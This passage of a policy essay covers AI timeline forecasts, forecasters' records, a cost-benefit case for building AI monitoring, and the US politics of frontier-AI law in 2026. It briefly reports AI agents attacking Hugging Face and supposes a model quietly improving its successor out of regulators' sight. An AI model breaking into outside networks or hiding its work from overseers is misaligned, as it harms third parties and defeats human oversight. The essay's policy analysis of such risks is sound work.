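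Tadepalli (2026) at first endorsed METR's findings but later changed his mind about what they implied. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, he argues that Anthropic probably gave its more productive researchers more chips for experiments, which could explain much of the acceleration. He also doubts the staff polls that reported speed-ups of up to 12-fold. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than lose frontier AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such trade-offs, their typical answers implied a speed-up of about 1.3-fold.

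Tadepalli also objects that faster AI research may not quickly lead to AI that surpasses experts in every field, because progress elsewhere may depend on data that AI companies cannot collect in-house. This is a good reason to doubt the forecast of 35 to 65 per cent. It is less reassuring about whether governments could still restrain AI, since Barnett's loop requires only a model that is good at AI research.

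The tasks that AI completes inside AI companies are also much shorter than forecasts suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark extrapolations with data on these tasks at OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. A model can still speed up research by doing many short tasks, but a gap this large is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI will replace the whole research staff within months.

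In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes a position in between. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and thinks it is unlikely but a realistic possibility that humanity will pass a point of no return that year. He would reject any plan that works only if AI arrives by then, or that assumes it won't.

### What a forecaster's record can show

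One way to choose between these forecasts is to compare the forecasters' past accuracy. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they predicted for the next six months generally took between six and 18 months.

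Todd's own errors were also mostly underestimates of AI progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. The biggest miss was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematics problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. Forecasters were right, however, to expect little effect on employment or economic output so far.

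The accuracy of AI forecasts depends on the forecaster and the time horizon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close. Respondents expected 40 per cent on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7. Their largest error was on a hacking benchmark, where they expected 62 per cent and AI scored 82. Six years after an older survey of 352 AI scientists, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the survey's 32 milestones and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. The later survey's miss on mathematics shows that one accurate set of forecasts doesn't guarantee the next will be accurate.

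Eighteen months is also a short test, and the forecasts were not independent. When progress speeds up, everyone who expected fast progress looks right on dozens of questions at once, although they may have been right only about the pace. Benchmark scores are weak evidence of whether AI can run a research programme, and forecasts about that have not yet been tested.

The AI Futures Project's forecasting record is mixed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in the group's best-known scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75 per cent. The group had therefore expected faster progress than occurred, while nearly everyone else had expected slower. Its forecasts have also changed a great deal. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for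 fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported in August that little had changed, but a sharp revision followed in November.

Forecasters are right to change a forecast when evidence arrives, but the size of the change deserves scrutiny. To move from a 4 per cent chance to even odds, a forecaster needs evidence that is 24 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. One heavily redacted study of one company may not be that strong, though the group had other evidence and suspects that its earlier model was wrong. Todd's results justify distrust of anyone who is sure that AI will develop slowly, but not certainty about 2027.

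### Prepare now or wait a year?

To decide whether to prepare, governments need to compare what they would lose by preparing unnecessarily with the risk of being too late. They can do this without an exact date. A simple example with invented numbers can show the comparison.

A government can build a $20 billion monitoring system now or in a year. Restraint has an 80 per cent chance of proving unnecessary, and waiting a year would reveal this and save the money. The expected waste from building now is therefore 0.8 × $20 billion, or $16 billion.

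If the government waits, it has a 2 per cent chance of losing the ability to restrain AI during the year. Losing that ability matters only in the 20 per cent of cases where restraint is needed, and then it causes $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm from waiting is 0.02 × 0.2 × $10 trillion, or $40 billion. The government should prepare now if doing so would prevent the loss.

| Assumption | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
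|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $16 billion | $40 billion | Act |
| The system costs twice as much | $32 billion | $40 billion | Act |
| The chance of losing the option is 0.5 per cent | $16 billion | $10 billion | Wait |
| Preparation prevents only a quarter of such losses | $46 billion | $40 billion | Wait |
| There is a 0.3 per cent chance of disastrous abuse in the extra year | $46 billion | $40 billion | Wait |

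Doubling the price of the system does not change the decision, so Barnett's claim that preparation is cheap could be far from correct without affecting the result. Small probabilities of very large harm matter far more. In the starting case, the decision reverses when the chance of losing the option falls below 0.8 per cent. In the last row, a 0.3 per cent chance that someone uses the monitoring system to do equally great harm is enough to reverse it.

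Whether to act now depends mainly on whether the measures would work and whether officials would abuse them. Both questions have been studied much less than the date of superintelligence, though the forecasts matter less than the argument over them suggests. A sceptic who sees only a 5 per cent chance that governments will lose the ability to restrain AI in 2027 should still act now if preparation would prevent one in six such losses, while someone who sees a 50 per cent chance should wait if preparation would prevent almost none.

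The $10 trillion estimate of the harm is far too low for human extinction, and raising it also strengthens the case for acting. But the monitoring system could become the basis of a permanent dictatorship, and that similarly enormous harm counts against acting. Governments would still face this risk if they counted only the irreversible harms that AI causes directly.

### Rules that fix the wrong target

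An early rule can also fail because the people who write it misunderstand what they are regulating. Compute thresholds have already lost some of their value as developers moved effort from pre-training to later stages. Barnett's regime could have the same problem on a larger scale because it depends on a sharp difference between training a model and running it, which Barnett acknowledges reflects current methods and may blur. If governments required every chip to carry a monitor designed around this difference, they might spend billions detecting the wrong activity, and the chips would stay in use for years after the mistake became clear. The agency and suppliers responsible for the monitors would also have reasons to defend them. People who expect society to adopt AI slowly see this risk as a reason to learn more before choosing a rule.

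Collingridge wanted people to make decisions that they could correct quickly and cheaply if they proved wrong, rather than rely on better prediction, which he did not think would solve the dilemma. Barnett's proposals differ greatly by that standard. A legislature can repeal a reporting rule or let it expire, and what officials have learned by then remains useful. Research into chip monitors does not commit anyone to installing them. A worldwide requirement that chips stop working without permission is much harder to undo, since it needs years of manufacturing and an agreement between rival states.

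Congress could let an agency change a threshold or redefine what counts as a dangerous model as methods change, which would keep the rule up to date. But a hostile official could use the same discretion to target one company. An expiry date would limit that risk, because officials would have to return to Congress and defend how they had used the power. It would also give Congress regular chances to drop the rule, including when the danger is real but nobody can see it yet.

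## When does political action become possible?

A government may have the technical means to restrain AI but lack the votes to use them. Legislatures often ignore a problem for years and then pass a law about it within weeks. The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain this in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on interviews with hundreds of people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington.

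### Kingdon's policy windows

Kingdon divided policymaking into three "streams". In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists write and revise proposals, often for years before anyone in power takes an interest. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of personnel and shifts in the national mood. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe a policy window as an often brief opportunity to join all three.

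Proposals have to exist before a policy window opens. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, and that many windows open but most close unused. A Commons Library summary of Kingdon's book lists the usual reasons windows close: people believe someone has fixed the problem, a crisis passes, a key official leaves, or no single proposal wins enough support.

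The framework is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance because nobody can directly measure how favourable a political moment is. It still helps identify which condition was missing at each point in 2026.

### From Mythos to the midterms

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its flaw-finding model. The announcement gave officials a specific problem to address, and Trump's voluntary order followed in June. Proposals for binding rules already existed, but Trump opposed them and his party controlled Congress.

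After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the danger became much easier to explain to voters, but Congress still did not act. On 15 September, Roll Call reported that no bill had a critical mass of support. The proposals included the FRONTIER Act and a bill from senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, who had not released its text. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted to require a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Several Republican senators said they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

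The White House accord came two weeks later, about eleven weeks after the attack. A voluntary deal can end an opportunity for political action by persuading people that the problem has been dealt with, but this one does not seem to have had that effect. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 11 per cent in August 2026, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in early October, after the accord. Chance could explain part of a five-point rise between two polls, but it is very unlikely to explain a tripling in ten months.

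The politics changed on 3 November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to an Associated Press count cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). The result should not be read as a mandate on AI, because about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

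### What voters want, and how much they want it

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll from late September, found that 86 per cent of respondents thought AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9 per cent said they should not. Given four options for the pace of development, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. The sample was 1,202 adults, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

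*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8 per cent too slowly. The share who said too quickly was 76 per cent among Democrats and 54 per cent among Republicans.

These majorities are large, but the questions made agreement easy. "Independent safety standards" could mean anything from a short checklist to a ban on certain training runs. The Quinnipiac question mentioned slower development as a drawback, but not the possibility of falling behind China. In the same poll, 69 per cent thought it important to stay ahead of China, and Claims Journal points out that nobody knows how respondents would rank that against safety.

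How strongly voters feel about an issue matters more to a legislator than how many of them agree. In a Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But in a Navigator poll, only 21 per cent put AI among their top five issues, while 61 per cent included inflation and the cost of living. A senator who votes against an AI bill can therefore expect most constituents to disagree but few to change their vote because of it.

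Voters also don't associate the issue with either party. In Labow's poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. This makes a bipartisan law easier to imagine, because supporting one would not hand the other side a victory, but it also means neither party can expect much reward for passing one.

Much of the anger is about data centres rather than frontier models. Seventy-two per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents would oppose a data centre in their community, up from 65 per cent in March. Chuck Schumer, the likely Senate majority leader, has named the energy costs of data centres as a priority. Congress could satisfy many voters by lowering their electricity bills without regulating frontier models.

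### What the new Congress can do

The morning after the election, Hashim wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the result might decide AI policy, even though AI had not decided people's votes. On the early count, Democrats could have 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would have to persuade four Republicans. Hashim expected a bill requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models to pass in the first few months of 2027.

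Trump would still have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need another 11 senators and 29 representatives on those figures. Hashim thinks Trump might sign, partly because he hates losing and may replace the advisers who brought him to this point. But AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, says any such law faces "steep odds" while he is in office.

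The same report quotes Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, who thinks legislation is much more likely than people expect. He suggests Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year. Trump could veto that bill too, but he would lose everything else in it. Committee chairs can also compel executives to testify without Trump's consent, which keeps attention on the problem and puts evidence on the record for a later bill.

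Attention alone may not produce regulation. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises a warning from the technology journalist Casey Newton, who recalls that Congress argued about social media for years after the 2016 election but never passed meaningful regulation, and that most of the action came from judges and juries instead. The parties disagreed about what was wrong with social media, since many Republicans objected to censorship and many Democrats to misinformation. They are closer on AI, where Labow found that similar shares of both parties want the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

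### Who says the window is closing?

People who warn of a closing window for political action often mean different opportunities. According to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026), the UN's scientific panel on AI warned in its preliminary report of 1 July that the chance to establish effective global oversight was still open but might not last. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. As these two countries pull ahead, others have less to bargain with. The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which lawmakers wait for reliable data and the technology has changed by the time they get it.

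The panel's experts serve in a personal capacity and cannot write rules. But the United Nations created the panel, and the report came out five days before a UN conference on AI governance, so a call for global rules also supports the UN, which would host the talks.

The European Union took more than three years to pass its AI Act. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, estimates that effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold each year, based on a four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute and a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. Over three years, that compounds to between about 1,700 and 3,400 times, so companies can be far beyond the technology a law describes by the time it passes.

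CFG worries that the AI Act was premature and will be hard to amend. Rather than simply urging legislators to hurry, it wants more technical experts in government, faster ways to update rules, and better foresight. CFG produces foresight work itself, so it has an interest in that last recommendation. Its evidence also dates from mid-2025. California has since passed SB 53 within a single year's session, although writing a disclosure law is much easier than setting up a testing system.

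In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei writes that if current trends continue for another year or two, they will probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and that Congress can take longer than that to act. He does not regret waiting, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, and a detailed law would probably have missed them. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first. He thinks Mythos settled that question and made binding rules appropriate, on the model of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft.

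Amodei published the essay alongside Anthropic's draft legislation, which the company promised to support with substantial funding. He wrote that tougher measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon" but that it was too early to propose them. Within three months he was calling for a slowdown. Either the evidence changed very quickly that summer, or he was wrong in June to think it was too early.

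Urgency helps people who already have a proposal. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) notes that the heads of three leading AI companies published plans within five weeks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a regulator like the one for aviation. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded body like FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted a US-led international forum similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Görgen calls these institutions "pre-designed by the regulated". By contrast, *We Must Act Now*, a four-sentence statement that more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed in July, asked for guardrails but gave no one a specific duty.

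Görgen advises Brazil's development ministry and has reason to resist rules made in Washington, but the complaint fits Kingdon's account well. If companies write most of the finished proposals, a sudden opening for political action will favour their ideas even if nobody lobbies improperly.

Some safety advocates argue that political will, rather than research, is now in short supply. They point out that a warning event changes the minds only of officials who already understand the risk, and many officials have never discussed it. These advocates have a financial interest in the argument, since they would receive the money if funders agreed. Still, Congress had at least four bills to choose from in September and passed none, which is hard to explain by a lack of policy ideas.

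### Will it take a crisis?

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that warnings will be enough, at least internationally. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, their paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, came out in March, before Mythos. They argue that the United States sees no reason to bind its own industry by treaty, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. They think rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. A crisis shortens the time for decisions and makes it harder for any one party to block them.

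The crises Wilkinson and colleagues discuss include the Chernobyl accident of 1986, the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017. Governments adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl. They created the Financial Stability Board about seven months after Lehman Brothers collapsed, but took more than two years to agree on the Basel III rules for banks. In each case they could build on existing institutions. The IAEA had existed since 1957, and the board replaced an older forum. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning that a crisis does not guarantee cooperation.

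An AI crisis could come too late to help. The Chernobyl reactor could not copy itself, so governments had time to learn from the accident. They would have much less time if an AI model had spread to servers around the world or its developer had published the weights. Events in the summer of 2026 also suggest that moderate incidents have limited effects. An attack by hundreds of agents, which killed nobody, led to voluntary pledges. If only a much larger disaster would produce a treaty, it is dangerous to wait for that disaster.

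People may also blame the wrong cause. The United States took seven months to publicly attribute the WannaCry attack to North Korea. If a criminal used a stolen model to shut down a power grid, Congress might punish the developer, a foreign government or open-weight models in general before investigators had identified the model. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare public explanations in advance, partly to prevent this.

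Haste can produce bad law as well. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government used one section of the act to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the section did not authorise this. A hurried AI law could give officials surveillance powers that outlast the emergency.

Wilkinson and colleagues recognize these dangers and want governments to prepare now. They recommend drafting treaty modules, including "red lines" for unacceptable risks, and giving AI safety institutes the money and legal authority to lead a crisis response. They also want governments to set up shutdown procedures, private channels between rival states, and ways for companies to share information quickly. Chatham House's work includes bringing diplomats and experts together, so its researchers can be expected to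 value such networks. But most of these measures would be useful even without a crisis, and in Kingdon's terms they add proposals to the policy stream before the issue gets attention.

Their argument is weaker for national laws. An American statute doesn't require China's consent, and an election has created an opportunity for one without any catastrophe. In March, the researchers also described AI as a peripheral concern for decision-makers and expected this to change within 24 months, but in the United States it changed in about six.

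### How long would a law take?

The new Congress meets in January 2027. On the fastest plausible route, sponsors would revise a bill like the SAFE AI Act in a month, and both chambers would pass it in two more. The table adds the Act's 18-month delay to this route and to slower ones, and shows the effect of a shorter delay.

| Route from January 2027 | Law signed | Testing starts after 18 months | Testing starts after 6 months |
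|---|---|---|---|
| One month to redraft, two to pass | End of March 2027 | End of September 2028 | End of September 2027 |
| A year in Congress | January 2028 | July 2029 | July 2028 |
| Trump blocks it and the next president signs | April 2029 | October 2030 | October 2029 |
| Three years, roughly the EU's pace | January 2030 | July 2031 | July 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's estimates for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher range from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method. Even on the fastest route, routine testing would begin about three months after the latest of these estimates. For testing to start by the end of June 2028, Congress would have to pass the law by the end of December 2026, before its new members take their seats. Amodei's "year or two" from June 2026 also ends around June 2028.

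Those forecasts may well be too early. If each were two years later, the range would run from February 2029 to mid-2030. The fastest law would then take effect in time, a law that spent a year in Congress would take effect within that range, and one that waited for the next president would still be late.

On the fastest route, the 18-month delay built into the bill is six times as long as the time needed to write and pass it. Cutting the delay to six months would save a year, which is more than Congress could save by moving faster. But a new regulator would have less time to hire people who can test a model competently, and weak tests might give false reassurance. Congress could instead stagger the duties, requiring incident reports and access for outside assessors within weeks and full government testing later. Companies would probably start preparing as soon as the president signed the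 bill, so the 18 months would not be entirely wasted.

### What emergency powers would change

The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would not be subject to an 18-month delay, so officials could order a company to halt a dangerous model as early as spring 2027. Such an order could also cover training, which June's export controls on Fable 5 did not.

Until routine testing began, however, officials would have to get their warnings from voluntary tests, state incident reports, whistleblowers and the auditors companies hire under the White House accord. These sources might reveal that an agent had attacked another company, but would be much less likely to reveal that a model was quietly improving its successor.

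The person who holds the power matters too. Trump, who has called the danger a "hoax", also wrote in September that he already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. A president who sees no danger may never use an emergency power, and one who dislikes a particular company may use it too readily. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest defining the triggers in advance and keeping the powers under democratic control. For example, a law could require a 72-hour halt whenever an agent breaks into an outside network, and a judge's approval for any extension. Such a rule would remove some of a president's discretion both to ignore a danger and to act too readily, but it would work only for dangers its drafters had foreseen.

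### How to tell whether a deadline was wrong

A warning that time is running out is useful only if some observation could count against it. The claims about 2026 and 2027 differ widely in how testable they are.

| Claim | Date given | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of common global rules is closing (UN panel) | None | Governments agree on effective rules many years from now |
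| Rule-making is too slow for AI (CFG) | None | Legislatures repeatedly pass and update rules that work within a year |
| Powerful AI is a year or two away if trends continue (Amodei) | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Trends continue and no such system exists by late 2028 |
| A strong frontier law will pass soon (Hashim) | First few months of 2027 | No such law by the middle of 2027 |
| Global coordination may need a crisis (Wilkinson and colleagues) | None | The United States and China sign an enforceable agreement without one |

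A missed date would show that a forecast was wrong about timing, but not that the danger was imaginary. Undated warnings are harder to judge because people can repeat them every year. CFG wrote in 2025 that the window was "rapidly narrowing". The political window has widened since then, as three American states have brought in laws on frontier models, the EU has gained the power to fine developers, and voters have become more concerned. CFG could reply that it meant the technical window, which may have narrowed over the same months.

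The most useful signs of whether the American political opening is closing will appear by the summer of 2027. It probably is closing if the share of people who put AI among their top five issues falls back towards 7 per cent, or if the sponsors of rival bills cannot agree on one text. Another opening can come, because Americans elect a new House every two years and will choose a president in 2028. Governments that miss this one will have to hope that the technical means of restraining AI still work when the next one comes.
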